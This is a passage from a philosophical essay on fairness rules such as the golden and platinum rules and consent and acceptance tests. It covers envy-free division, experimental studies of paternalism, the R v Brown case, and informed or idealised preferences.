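Huang considers three requests that seem to pose a problem for the Copper Rule. Somebody might ask us to kill a third person, kill the person asking, or kill ourselves. He thinks we can answer all three by working out what the rule already implies, without adding exceptions.

A request to kill a third person is the easiest to handle. The victim is the recipient of the act, so under the Copper Rule his wishes decide. When someone asks me to kill myself, I am the one who would die, and the person asking has no better claim to decide about my life than about a stranger's. But someone who asks me to kill *him* is the recipient. If he means it, the Copper Rule seems to require me to do it. The consent test doesn't require it, though his consent removes the test's only ground for forbidding it.

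Philosophy on the Move (2023) gives two less drastic examples. In the first, the golden rule forbids me to hit a masochist, but the Copper Rule might allow it. In the second, an addict begging on the pavement asks for money, but a coffee or a hot meal may be better for him. Giving him the meal fails the platinum rule because he didn't ask for it, but it passes the consent test because he can refuse it.

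Considering only the people an act is done to works less well when the act affects many people who disagree. If the village hall stays open until midnight, X gets the dancing he wants and Y loses her quiet evening, so the platinum rule requires the village both to keep the hall open late and to close it early. Under the consent test, Y can veto the late opening and X can veto the early closing, so the village can't choose either policy. Worse, a burglar can veto his own arrest. A defender could reply that the burglar gave up his veto by breaking into houses. Most people would accept that, but it relies on a view about punishment, not on anything he consented to.

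### People who can't answer

A doctor can't ask an unconscious man whether he wants antibiotics, so Chochinov recommends asking the family to imagine him as he was six months ago. They imagine sitting at his bedside and explaining that he has been unconscious for two days, that the doctor doesn't expect him to live through the night, and that he also has pneumonia, which is treatable in theory. Then they consider what he would say, rather than what they would want in his place.

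Asking relatives what the patient would choose is better than asking what they would want themselves, although their predictions are still wrong about a third of the time. The consent test requires the same guesswork. Taken strictly, it would forbid doctors from treating anyone who arrives unconscious, so it has to count the consent the patient would have given. This hypothetical consent doesn't give permission the way a signature does, and it is only as reliable as the family's estimate of what the patient wanted.

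The disability advocate Catherine Frazee told Scientific American that the attempt has value even when the family doesn't know either, because it leaves doctors humble about their choices. That may be true, but doctors still have to decide whether to give the antibiotics.

Some recipients have never had a relevant preference. A newborn, for example, has no earlier views on vaccination to consult. The seabird is a slightly easier case because, although it couldn't answer questions, the marquis could have learned something from the fact that it wasn't eating.

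Even with people who can talk, asking what they want takes time. Joseph Fins, a medical ethicist, thinks doctors usually get the time back because they stop giving patients things they don't want. Asking is worth the effort before a large present or an operation, but it would be odd before a small courtesy such as holding a door for a stranger.

### Shares that nobody would swap

Economists use a criterion called *no-envy* to let people judge by their own preferences without giving anyone everything they want. A division satisfies it if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Duncan Foley used the criterion in 1967, and Hal Varian developed it in *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* in 1974. "Envy" here means only preferring another person's share, which someone can do without resentment.

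The no-envy test works very well for the flatmates' chores. Each would rather have the other's job, so the rota fails the test, and swapping the jobs makes it pass. Nobody needs to know whether his dislike of cooking is stronger than her disgust at cleaning the bathroom.

An old method for dividing something between two people is for one to cut and the other to choose. Suppose Ana and Ben share a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla. Ana values the chocolate half at 8 and the vanilla half at 2, while Ben values them at 3 and 7. Each flavour is the same all the way through, so half of the chocolate is worth half as much as all of it.

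Ana doesn't know which piece Ben will take, so she makes the pieces equal by her own values:

1. She puts 5/8 of the chocolate in one piece. It is worth 5/8 × 8 = 5 to her.
2. The other piece has the remaining 3/8 of the chocolate and all the vanilla. It is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to her.
3. To Ben the first piece is worth 5/8 × 3, or about 1.9. The second is worth 3/8 × 3 + 7, or about 8.1.
4. Ben takes the second piece, and Ana gets the first.

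Neither envies the other, because Ana thinks the pieces are equally good and Ben has the one he prefers. But Ana could also have made the pieces equal by putting half of each flavour in both, and then Ben would have got only 5. Or they could have skipped the cutting and given Ana all the chocolate and Ben all the vanilla.

| Division | Ana values her share at | Ana values Ben's share at | Ben values his share at | Ben values Ana's share at |
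|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each flavour for both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ana cuts as above, Ben chooses | 5 | 5 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| All chocolate to Ana, all vanilla to Ben | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

All three divisions satisfy no-envy. The half-and-half division is wasteful, since Ana and Ben both do better if she takes the chocolate and he takes the vanilla. For this reason Varian reserved the word "fair" for divisions that satisfy no-envy and are also efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. This rules out half-and-half but leaves the other two. Going from cut-and-choose to one flavour each would give Ana 3 more and Ben about 1.1 less, and Ben might object even though her gain is larger than his loss.

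The acceptance test rules out a division of the cake that both Ana and Ben like. If Ana gives Ben the vanilla half, she has to ask whether she would accept it from him, and she wouldn't, because it is worth 2 out of 10 to her. If she cuts the cake and Ben chooses, she is in effect applying the test, because she doesn't know which piece she will get and makes sure that she could accept either. Ben's choice then brings in his preferences, which the test leaves out.

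### Why strengths of preference don't matter

To check for envy, we compare two shares on one person's scale. If *U* is that person's utility, they don't envy someone else when

*U*(own share) ≥ *U*(other person's share).

We never compare one person's numbers with another's. If we multiply all of Ben's numbers by 10, he values his share from cutting and choosing at 81 and Ana's at 19, so he still prefers his own. In fact, we only need to know how each person ranks the shares.

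Adding up utilities, unlike checking for envy, depends on the scale of each person's numbers. One flavour each gives a total of 15, and cutting and choosing gives about 13.1, so one flavour each seems better. But if we multiply Ben's numbers by 3, the totals become 29 and about 29.4, and the order reverses. The village had the same problem with Y's two scales. No-envy avoids this problem, but it doesn't rank the two divisions.

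The method also doesn't depend on Ben telling the truth about his tastes, because he shows what he prefers by taking it. But Ana can benefit from knowing his tastes. If she puts all the chocolate and 2/7 of the vanilla in one piece and the rest of the vanilla in the other, both pieces are worth 5 to Ben. She can add a crumb to the vanilla piece to make sure he takes it. She then gets almost 8.6 by her own valuation, while he gets barely more than 5 by his. Neither envies the other, but Ben may feel that he got less because Ana knew his tastes.

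### Where no-envy fails

Fairness also matters when nothing is being divided, as when the man returns his neighbour's car with an empty tank. We could treat whatever happens to people as their shares, but the results are strange. If a host insults one guest, that guest would gladly swap shares with another. But if the host insults all the guests equally, nobody would gain by swapping, so the dinner satisfies no-envy even though every guest was treated badly.

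The host may also satisfy no-envy by serving everyone broccoli. Guests who hate it have no reason to want anyone else's plate, because every plate holds the same thing. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in 1981. In his example, someone dividing an island's resources among a group trades them all for plovers' eggs and old claret, then hands out identical bundles. A man who hates both envies nobody, but he can fairly complain that the division ignored his tastes.

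Dworkin's remedy is an auction. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells and bids for the island's resources until nobody prefers what someone else has bought. The man who hates claret can bid for something else, so his preferences affect what the bundles contain as well as whether he envies anyone else's.

The criterion also ignores how people got the things being divided. If Ana stole the cake from Ben, her offer to cut it and let him choose isn't much of a concession. Nor does the criterion consider how people formed their preferences, so a woman who has learned to want very little may envy nobody even though she has almost nothing.

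Preferences cause another problem when some cost more to satisfy than others. Suppose Ana and Ben have $40 to share for lunch. Ben is happy with a $10 bowl of soup, but Ana has developed a taste for restaurants and needs $30 to enjoy her lunch as much. If Ana gets $30 and Ben gets $10, Ben will envy her, since he would rather have $30. No-envy therefore requires $20 each, which leaves Ana less satisfied than Ben. As with Rawls's lover of expensive wines, most people would say that Ana is responsible for her expensive taste and shouldn't get extra money to satisfy it.

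Giving each person $20 seems much less fair if Ana needs the $30 because an illness restricts what she can eat. No-envy still requires this split, because the money is the same. Dworkin wants to help people with disabilities, and bases the amount on the insurance people would have bought if they had all had equal money and an equal risk of disability. He doesn't extend this to tastes people are glad to have, but he thinks a craving someone wishes he could get rid of may count as a kind of handicap.

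Richard Arneson disagreed with Dworkin in 1989, in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*. Arneson thinks that people should have equal opportunities to satisfy their preferences, and that it is unfair for someone to be worse off through no choice or fault of their own. If the woman who finds an out-of-tune piano agonising is proud of her sensitive ear, Dworkin sees no reason to compensate her for it. For Arneson, it matters whether she could have avoided acquiring it. If she grew up in a family of violinists and had no say, she may have a claim to compensation even though she wouldn't want to change her ear.

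Arneson's question seems better for tastes that people never chose, but it is hard to answer. We would have to find out how Ana came to like restaurants and whether she could have stopped. To know how much to give her, we would also have to judge when her lunch satisfies her as much as Ben's soup satisfies him, and no-envy was designed to avoid that comparison between people.

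## Acting against what the recipient wants for the recipient's good

A dinner guest who has drunk too much decides to swim across the lake at midnight, and his host holds him back. He doesn't want this and hasn't agreed to it, so she breaks both the platinum rule and the consent test. Most people would still say she did the right thing, and the guest may well agree the next morning. The acceptance test gives a better answer here, because the host would want someone to hold her back if she were drunk. But the same reasoning would also let her interfere with sober people whenever she would accept such interference herself.

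### Paternalism and the unsafe bridge

Holding the guest back is paternalism. In the economist Max Grossmann's summary, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with someone's freedom, without their consent, and is justified by that person's own goals, values or welfare. A dentist who pulls out a tooth with the patient's agreement isn't being paternalistic, and neither is a police officer who stops a burglar to protect the householders.

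In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide.

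The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism, which fit Mill's two cases. *Soft* paternalism prevents choices that aren't really voluntary, because the person is ignorant, drunk or confused. *Hard* paternalism overrules a competent adult who knows what he is doing. Grossmann (2025) points out in *Paternalism and Deliberation* that other writers use the same terms for how restrictive an intervention is, so that a warning is soft and a ban is hard. In Feinberg's sense, which is used here, seizing the man at the bridge is soft paternalism, however roughly the official does it.

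Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, but the official has to know whether the man is aware of the danger. The man may have heard that the bridge is rotten and be crossing anyway because his daughter is stuck on the other side. If the official can't tell, he can hold the man long enough to ask. Mandatory waiting periods for buying a gun or getting divorced have a similar purpose, although they delay people who made up their minds months ago for just as long as people acting on impulse.

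### From "I would want someone to stop me" to "I may stop you"

The acceptance test seems to justify a great deal of paternalism. The argument goes like this:

1. If I were about to do what you are about to do, I would want someone to stop me.
2. So I would accept it if someone stopped me.
3. An act is fair if I would accept its being done to me.
4. So it is fair for me to stop you.

The conclusion follows if the acceptance test is the right definition of fairness, but the argument doesn't mention your good. To claim that I am stopping you for your own good, I need to add that what I would want in your place is good for you, and this premise assumes we have the same preferences.

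The premise is harmless at the bridge, since hardly anyone wants to fall into a river. But a cautious woman might have a brother who climbs mountains. He is sober and well trained, and he knows how many climbers die. She would want someone to stop her if she ever tried to climb a mountain, so the acceptance test allows her to hide his boots. It gives this result because she has imagined the climb with her own fear of heights and without his love of climbing.

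If the climber's sister reverses roles fully, she has to imagine loving climbing too. She may still say, "If I ever came to love something that dangerous, I'd want someone to stop me." The man who loves parties said much the same about his neighbour's dread of them. The argument is more convincing from the sister, because a fall could kill her brother and a quiet birthday wouldn't hurt anyone. But her brother could reply that if he ever became as timid as she is, he would want someone to make him climb.

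The test can also forbid paternalism that nearly everyone would welcome. A proud man might sincerely prefer getting soaked to having a stranger grab him by the collar. The test would then make it unfair for him to grab anyone else at the bridge.

### Consent before, afterwards and in imagination

Defenders of paternalism often say that the recipient does consent in some way, though not at the time. The strongest case is consent given beforehand. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged them to let him go. When he begged, they tied him tighter. This may not count as paternalism under Dworkin's conditions, since Odysseus had agreed to it.

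It was reasonable for the crew to follow his earlier instructions because he had predicted that the song would affect his judgment. Most changes of mind aren't like that. If the climber told his sister at twenty to stop him from climbing after forty, and at forty-one he is fit and eager to climb, he may have learned that forty isn't very old. It isn't obvious why she should still follow the instructions he gave at twenty.

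Asking beforehand may make people more willing to accept help. Bartling and Srinivasan (2025, *Paternalistic Interventions*) ran an experiment with a large US sample and found that people wanted more interventions in their own choices when they could withhold consent. Participants also preferred information to restrictions, and wanted more help if they thought they were likely to make mistakes.

Consent can also come afterwards. Dworkin suggests that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see the restrictions were wise. But when parents decide, they can only predict whether the child will come to agree. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) mentions a survey in which American parents' main worry about tattoos was that their child might regret one later. That worry is sensible, but the child may also regret letting her parents talk her out of a tattoo.

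Interfering can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Suppose parents make their daughter give up the violin for accountancy, and at thirty she is happy as an accountant and thanks them. If they had made her keep practising, she might have been happy as a violinist and thanked them for that. If she would have been grateful for either decision, her gratitude can't show which was right.

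The man at the bridge hasn't agreed to be stopped, but he would if he knew about the rotten planks. This is *hypothetical consent*, which doctors also rely on when a patient is unconscious. It is evidence of what a person wants, but it isn't permission. A buyer can't take a man's car and leave $5,000 on the doorstep just because the man would have sold it for that price. At the bridge, the evidence is enough because nobody has time to ask.

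How good the evidence is depends on what we change when we imagine him deciding. If we only tell him about the planks, he keeps his own aims, so the answer is still his. If we also give the climber his sister's attitude to danger, he will "agree" to stay at home, but that answer reflects her attitude rather than his.

The experiments in *Knowledge and Freedom* tested whether people respect hypothetical consent when they know exactly what it would be. One participant, the Chooser, could take a sure €15 or a lottery worth €16 on average. Another, the Choice Architect, could let him choose or impose one of the options. Intervention rates fell by more than 60% when the Chooser knew the lottery's odds. In one treatment, the Chooser didn't know the odds, but the Architect learned which option he would have preferred if he had known them.

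An Architect who cared only about his informed preference would impose that option. They did lean towards it, but their own preference affected what they imposed to a similar extent. Grossmann models this by supposing that an Architect gives each option a score of

*φU* + (1 − *φ*)*V*,

where *U* is 1 if she prefers that option and 0 if she doesn't, and *V* is the same for the Chooser. Someone who went entirely by the Chooser's preference would have a *φ* of 0, and someone who used only her own tastes would have a *φ* of 1. The estimate from the data was about one-third.

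Architects also favored the safe option more than either person's preference explains. When both preferred the sure €15, Architects imposed it 79.6% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed the lottery only 52.2% of the time. Perhaps they were afraid of being responsible for a loss.

### Whose preferences the restrictions follow

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied 303 Choice Architects in Cologne, who each decided which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered nothing now and €15 in six months, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The Architects could remove options but had to leave at least one. They could also send advice, so anyone who removed an option was doing more than expressing an opinion. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed.

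Architects removed the most impatient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% of them never removed anything. When they did remove an option, they thought it made the other person better off 65% of the time, so most of the removals were probably well meant.

The restrictions only partly followed the Choosers' preferences. Architects sometimes learned how a Chooser had described himself, and they let one who regretted being impatient take about €0.31 less in immediate payment than one who was happy being impatient. But the Architects' own patience mattered more. Among those who ever removed an option, the most patient allowed about €1 less in immediate payment than the least patient.

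This result counts against the argument that begins "I would want someone to stop me". The people with most reason to say that are those who give in to temptation and wish they didn't. But the patient Architects were the strictest, whereas the impatient ones would have been if Architects were generalising from their own weaknesses. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that people behave as if they are trying to make others live up to the ideals they have for themselves.

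German participants showed the same pattern when asked about taxes in Switzerland, which they wouldn't have to pay. Non-smokers favoured raising the tobacco tax more than smokers did, and people who rarely binged on alcohol favoured raising the alcohol tax more than people who often binged. A non-smoker can honestly say he would accept a tobacco tax, because he would never have to pay it. So people who have nothing to lose from a restriction pass the acceptance test most easily, and they are poorly placed to notice what others would lose.

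People who remove others' options may also misjudge how many people they are restricting. Like the students in the false consensus experiments, the Architects expected others to choose as they would. Among those who removed options, 29.5% of the most patient quarter restricted more people than they thought, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

Brütt and Ernst (2025), in *Far from free*, repeated the experiment with 600 Architects representative of the US population. Each Architect made decisions for one person very similar to them in characteristics such as religion, politics and education, and for one very different person. They restricted both about equally often. But with similar people, the restrictions depended more on what the Architects believed the other person wanted, and with different people, more on what the Architects wanted themselves. The reverse would make more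 sense, because a person's own preferences are a worse guide to what people unlike them want.

In an earlier study, *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), participants from the general US population could intervene for someone choosing between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. They knew that this person preferred the $4 but had the odds wrong and was about to choose the gamble. Some participants could take away the choice and give the person the $4. Others could only tell the person the correct odds.

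In the first study, with 8,004 participants, about 87% of those who could correct the mistake did so, but only about 32% of those who could take away the choice did. It made little difference whether the person had miscalculated the odds or received false information. Taking away the choice would have been soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, because the person was choosing by mistake. Like the official at the bridge, the participants who had this option couldn't warn him. More of them might have intervened if he had been about to lose more than $4.

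A second study, with 6,033 participants, added a group who had to choose one of the two options for the recipient. About 70% gave him the $4, and the other 30% gave him the gamble even though they knew he didn't want it. Participants who liked taking risks themselves were the most likely to do this. They were in the same position as Ann when she manages Ben's savings after he has told her that he hates gambling.

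In this study, 35.4% of participants took away the person's choice when they could. Subtracting that from the 69.8% who thought he should have the $4 leaves 34.4% who apparently wanted him to get what he preferred but weren't willing to force it on him. So about a third of Americans seem to respect both a person's preferences and the person's freedom to act against those preferences by mistake.

### Seventy people who gain and thirty who lose

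Even a restriction that suits most people can do more harm than good. Suppose a rule makes 100 employees pay into a pension. Seventy of them gain 3 units each, because they would otherwise have spent the money and regretted it. The other thirty lose 10 each, because they need the money now to pay off expensive debts. The total is

70 × 3 − 30 × 10 = −90.

If we asked a random employee whether they would accept the rule, there would be a 70% chance of a yes, and the rule would easily win a vote. Neither result reflects how much the thirty lose. (As with the village hall, adding the numbers up assumes that everyone's units are worth the same.)

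A favourable average can also mislead. If the thirty lost only 5 each, the total would be +60, an average gain of 0.6 per employee, but no employee would gain 0.6. The thirty would still be worse off, so it would be false to tell them that the rule is good for them, even though it is good for other employees.

The obvious response to mixed preferences is to set a *default*, which applies to everyone who doesn't choose something else. The employer can enroll everyone in the pension and let the thirty opt out, or enroll no one and let the seventy join. Suppose the time and effort of switching reduces a person's gain by 1 unit, and some people who would benefit from switching never do. The table shows the total gain from each default.

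| Share of those who should switch but never do | In unless they opt out | Out unless they join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 140 |
| 10% | 153 | 126 |
| 50% | 45 | 70 |
| Everyone | −90 | 0 |

Both are better than compulsion as long as somebody who should switch does so. The majority's preference is the better default unless more than about 31% of those who should switch fail to do so. Beyond that point it is better to leave people out by default, because a person who wrongly stays in loses 10, while one who wrongly stays out misses a gain of only 3. The employer could also make everyone fill in a form. Each person would lose 1 unit by doing so, but the total would be 110 whatever people's habits are, so this is the best policy when about half of them would never switch.

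Real defaults can strongly affect what people do. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites a well-known study of American retirement plans, in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. The figures can't show how many of the extra savers were like the seventy and how many were like the thirty, though the result is usually presented as a success.

The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, favours policies like this, which he and the economist Richard Thaler call libertarian paternalism because people remain free to choose. He also accepts some bans and mandates. Critics reply that a default works largely because people don't choose. An employee who never opened the letter hasn't agreed to anything, and the freedom to opt out is of little use to him if he doesn't know about it. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing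 Consent*, found that many people close cookie banners without making a choice, and that many are confused about what closing them does.

Staying with a default may therefore be very weak evidence of what someone wants. Someone also has to choose the default, and the German experiment suggests that patient people will choose one that favours patience. Opting out is hardest for people who are busy, ill or bad at paperwork, and some of them may be among the thirty with the debts.

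Gentler measures don't necessarily replace bans, either. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, a Chooser faced 25 boxes, each worth $20, one of which would wipe out all his winnings. Opening five boxes gave an 80% chance of $100, and opening twelve gave a 52% chance of $240. Other people could cap the number he opened. Grossmann expected that they might relax the cap if the Chooser had a day to think, but they didn't. When they could impose the wait themselves, those who did so added it to the cap without loosening the cap.

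### Injuries that people agree to

In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to uphold the convictions of a group of men for assault and wounding. The men had injured each other for sexual pleasure over about ten years, willingly and in private, and none of the injuries was permanent. The majority ruled that consent was no defence to causing actual bodily harm unless there was a good reason to allow the activity, as there is with surgery, boxing and tattooing.

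The decision was only partly paternalistic. The majority were worried that the men might injure or infect each other more seriously, but they also wanted to protect young people who might join in, and they thought a civilised society shouldn't tolerate cruelty. Lord Mustill, who dissented, thought the case was about private sexual behaviour and didn't see enough reason to make it a crime.

The man causing the injury would accept the same from the man receiving it, who had agreed to it and wanted it, so differing preferences between evaluator and recipient aren't the problem here. The acceptance test, the consent test and the platinum rule therefore all permit what they did.

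A judge who applied the acceptance test to himself would get a different answer, because he presumably wouldn't accept sadomasochistic acts being done to him. But he should also apply the test to his own act of punishing people for something they enjoy and agree to. If he has no interest in sadomasochism, he can accept a ban on it as easily as a non-smoker accepts a tobacco tax. He might be less willing to accept a prison sentence for boxing if he were a boxer.

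The two people who meet every week to tear out each other's fingernails present the same difficulty. The appeal to dignity that Izzidien and colleagues make in reply is meant to show that the pair contradict themselves. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Each of them consents, so each accepts that consent matters and that a person may refuse it.
2. They therefore accept that people have a status that stones don't have, since nobody wrongs a stone by breaking it. This status is human dignity.
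3. Nobody can suspend a person's dignity, including their own. Even a criminal keeps it during punishment.
4. Violent torture is incompatible with dignity.
5. So the pair believe in human dignity and act against it.

The first three steps are plausible enough, but the fourth is a problem because it relies on a different idea of dignity. In the first two steps, people have dignity because they can decide what happens to their own bodies. Respecting dignity in that sense would seem to mean letting the pair decide. To reach the fourth step, we have to add that some treatment is degrading whatever the person receiving it thinks. The pair can reject that without contradicting anything they believe about consent.

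Izzidien and colleagues add that if agreed torture became normal, torturers could claim that their victims had consented. This is a real danger, but it is a reason to demand good evidence of consent, as we do before surgery. They also suggest that social evolution tends to eliminate such practices, but admit that this doesn't settle what is right.

Finally, they say that the wishes of wider society count. If so, the pair's acceptance no longer decides whether their act is fair, and an unpopular minority has little protection. In 1950, for example, most people in Britain would probably have objected to any sex between men, and the law made it a crime.

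Dignity therefore seems to be a separate value, which Izzidien and colleagues add to the acceptance test to avoid a result they don't like. They may be right to add it. Many people would feel that something was wrong with the weekly meetings even if they were certain both people had agreed. But then an act can be wrong even when it is acceptable to everyone involved. The definition doesn't allow this if wronging someone in this way counts as treating them unfairly.

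Some reasons to interfere don't depend on dignity. A request to have a fingernail torn out is strange enough that a friend should check whether the person is sober, well and free from pressure. This is soft paternalism, and it gives the friend no further reason to object if the person passes the check every week. If the person asks to have a hand cut off, the friend can also refuse for the sake of the person's future self, who in twenty years will still have to live without the hand and can't be asked now. That reason doesn't apply to a fingernail, because it grows back.

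## Replacing actual preferences with informed or idealised ones

The man at Mill's unsafe bridge wants to cross only because he doesn't know the planks are rotten. It seems better to go by his *idealised preference*, which is what he would prefer if he were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. The acceptance test might benefit from the same correction, but we could apply it to the evaluator's preferences, the recipient's or both, and the choice can change the verdict.

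Suppose a singer has a lump in her throat. She refuses treatment because she thinks the lump is harmless, and her doctor, who has looked at the wrong scan, thinks so too. In fact it is cancer. Surgery would give her a 90% chance of survival but destroy her voice, while radiotherapy would give her a 75% chance and spare it. If each of them knew this, the doctor would accept only surgery in the singer's place, but the singer would accept only radiotherapy, because she can't imagine wanting to live without singing.

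| Who has to accept | Surgery | Radiotherapy | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor or the singer, as they are now | No | No | Yes |
| The doctor, if informed | Yes | No | No |
| The singer, if informed | No | Yes | No |
| Both, if informed | No | No | No |

If their preferences are left uncorrected, the doctor and the singer agree on a plan that will probably kill the singer. Correcting the doctor's preferences favours surgery, and correcting the singer's favours radiotherapy. If both have to accept the plan, every option open to the doctor is unfair, including doing nothing.

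Correcting only the singer's preferences seems best, since it is her throat. But what the doctor would accept then plays no part, and we are left with an informed version of the platinum rule. In practice, the doctor should find the right scan and show it to her. Idealised preferences matter more if the singer doesn't believe the scan, or is unconscious by the time the doctor finds it.

### Four kinds of correction

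Gensler excludes flawed desires when applying the golden rule. Tapper reports his examples of an immoral desire, wanting others to help you do evil, and an unhealthy one, wanting everyone to hurt you. Desires based on false information are also flawed. When people ask whether we should beat up a masochist because he wants us to, Gensler answers that the golden rule doesn't force us to cater to "crazy desires", according to The Catholic Register.

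False information is the easiest of these flaws to identify, and excluding it corrects for the doctor's mistake about the scan. Excluding immoral desires is a problem for a definition of fairness, because someone who can already tell which desires are immoral has little need for the test. Even calling a desire "unhealthy" can involve a moral judgement. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a conscientious evaluator in 1970 could have dismissed a gay man's wishes on medical advice.

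Richard Brandt tried to avoid such words in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. A man who has hated fish since bad haddock made him ill at six might lose his dislike if he thought often enough about how harmless most fish is. If he still hated it afterwards, his dislike would count as rational, and nobody would have to judge whether it was sensible.

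Peter Railton instead imagines an informed adviser. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear liquids, so on Railton's account that is what is good for him. The adviser says what the actual Lonnie should want, not what the adviser would want for himself, because the two are in different situations. For example, a fully informed person has no use for a map, but he would want his lost and ignorant self to look for one.

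Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that the adviser can't reasonably want people to have desires that would be irrational for them. While the singer believes that her lump is harmless, it would be irrational for her to want radiotherapy. So the desires the adviser can reasonably want her to have depend on what he could reliably get her to believe. If she trusts nobody who disagrees with her, he may not be able to convince her of much.

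Roderick Firth corrects the evaluator much more thoroughly than Gensler does. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), he proposes that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine how everyone is affected. He has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone, and he is consistent and otherwise normal. He wouldn't mix up two scans, and he has no reason to prefer the doctor's attitude to singing over the singer's. But his approval is a different test from the golden rule, because he doesn't ask whether he would accept the act if someone did it to him.

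### One mind and many lives

An adviser who is fully informed about someone's options has to know what many different lives are like. The philosopher David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that this makes the approach unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the blogger Gwern, divides his argument according to how the adviser might learn about the lives:

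- She could rely on descriptions, but she would miss whatever people can learn only from experience.
- She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories would change the later ones. Sobel, who repeats the example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), points out that someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a particular first kiss would have been like.
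- She could forget each life before starting the next. Every first kiss would then be a real first kiss, but she would judge each life from within it, and her judgements might conflict.

Connie Rosati made the related objection in 1995 that what people notice and enjoy in a life depends on what they are like. The adviser would need two incompatible temperaments to appreciate both a hermit's solitude and a politician's crowds. With only one, she would judge one of the lives unfairly.

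The post also collects replies. Stephen Campbell argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, just as people can say which ice cream they like without being able to rank every flavour exactly. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser can assess a life without taking the point of view of the person living it. One reader adds that it isn't hard to choose between a day with a good book and a day being beaten up by angry baboons.

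These replies work for most choices, though the singer's choice may be too close for a rough ranking to settle. But she only has to compare two possible lives, and she can talk to people who have had each treatment. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues against idealising desires at all, but he allows that a theory that required less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Bernard Williams, for example, required only that a person have no false beliefs.

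L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem even for a choice between two lives. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it and no human could understand why. Her main real-life example is having a child. A woman who doesn't want children may have a daughter and be delighted with her a year later, partly because motherhood has changed what she wants.

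Suppose a woman with two children tells a childless friend, "You'd want children if you knew what it was like." That may be true, but the friend could say something similar about the freedom of her own life at forty-five. Each would probably be glad of the life she had led. It isn't clear which attitude is the informed one, because learning what either life is like may also make a person favour it.

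*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that what matters is how someone feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about a life she never led. We would then compare her satisfaction as a mother with her satisfaction as a woman without children, instead of asking which life she prefers. This avoids choosing between her two sets of preferences, but the comparison is nearly as hard as comparing the satisfaction of two different people.

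Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover who they would become. This is reasonable advice for the childless woman, but it doesn't help her friend, who can't decide on her behalf that she should find out.

### Correcting a mistake or adding a value

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that preferences make things good should want to correct them. As Sobel explains, Enoch compares correcting preferences to checking a watch's batteries. Checking them makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it ten o'clock, there would be no point in checking. Enoch suspects that philosophers correct people's preferences because they already have an idea of what is good and want the corrected preferences to match it.

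Sobel, once a critic of informed preferences, now defends them, and he replies with the example of an ice cream tasting. The organisers have people cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure that everyone is equally hungry and vary the order. They do this to give each taster an accurate idea of the ice cream, and they can do it without knowing which flavour anyone *should* like. Sobel thinks the same is true of other preferences. If a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, she wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get.

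This gives a good answer to the man who loves parties when he claims that his neighbour would enjoy one if she knew what it was like. If she has had three surprise parties and dreaded every minute, she already knows what they are like for her, and he lacks that information.

But Sobel's reply doesn't settle which facts to present, or how vividly. The vegetarian host may believe that his guest would stop wanting steak after a day in a slaughterhouse, and he may be right. A day in an operating theatre might also put the guest off having his appendix out, but we wouldn't call that his informed preference. The host will say that the cow's death is relevant to eating steak, but the sight of blood is irrelevant to having an operation. The guest may disagree that the cow's death is relevant. If the host decides which facts count, the preference he attributes to his guest will partly reflect his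 own values.

A more cautious approach is to correct only people's beliefs about how to get what they want. In an example of Williams's, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix tonic with petrol because he thinks the bottle contains gin. We can correct his mistake without asking what he would want if he knew everything, because he already wants gin. Similarly, the singer wants to live and to go on singing, and refusing treatment is a poor way to do either. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based theories, which is that the ends by which we judge a person's life mustn't be completely alien to her own. This approach is consistent with that intuition.

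The disadvantage is that her ends stay as they are, even if they came from ill treatment.

### Preferences shaped by having few options

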